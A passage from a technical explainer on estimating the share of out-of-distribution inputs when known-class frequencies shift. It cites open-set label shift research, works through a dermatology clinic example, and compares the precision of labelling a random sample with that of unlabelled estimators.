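Changes in the ID data are harder to handle, because all of these estimators treat any difference between wild and ID data as OOD. Suppose the true share is 1% and the mix of known classes shifts slightly, so that 48% of ID inputs fall in the bin instead of 50%. Best Bin Estimation, using the same bin and the old ID sample, then estimates the OOD share at 4.9%.

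Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, let the frequencies of the known classes change arbitrarily and one new class appear, but assume that inputs within each known class keep the same distribution. The learner estimates the share of every class, including the new one. They report 10% to 25% higher accuracy than earlier methods for adapting to new classes. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) studies statistical inference for these shares.

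Letting the frequencies of the known classes change requires a stronger assumption, that no part of the OOD data is distributed like any single known class, not just like the whole ID mixture. In the clinic with 60% eczema-like and 40% psoriasis-like photographs, the OOD share was 20% because the known cases had to be half eczema. If their frequencies can change, 60% eczema, 40% psoriasis and no new disease fits equally well, and the lower bound falls to zero.

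*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the conditions used to identify the new class under label shift are no longer enough if the appearance of the known classes changes too. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that few methods that adapt a classifier during use account for new classes.

Labelling a small random sample of the stream and counting the OOD inputs avoids these assumptions, as long as people can recognise OOD inputs. If the share is 10%, 500 labels give a standard error of 1.3 points, the same as the middle bin with 10,000 ID and 10,000 wild inputs. If the share is 1%, about 50 labels match the precision of those 20,000 unlabelled inputs, and 1,600 labels reduce the standard error to 0.25 points. The sample must include inputs the detector accepts, or an increase in the share could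 go unnoticed if the new OOD inputs all look like ID data.
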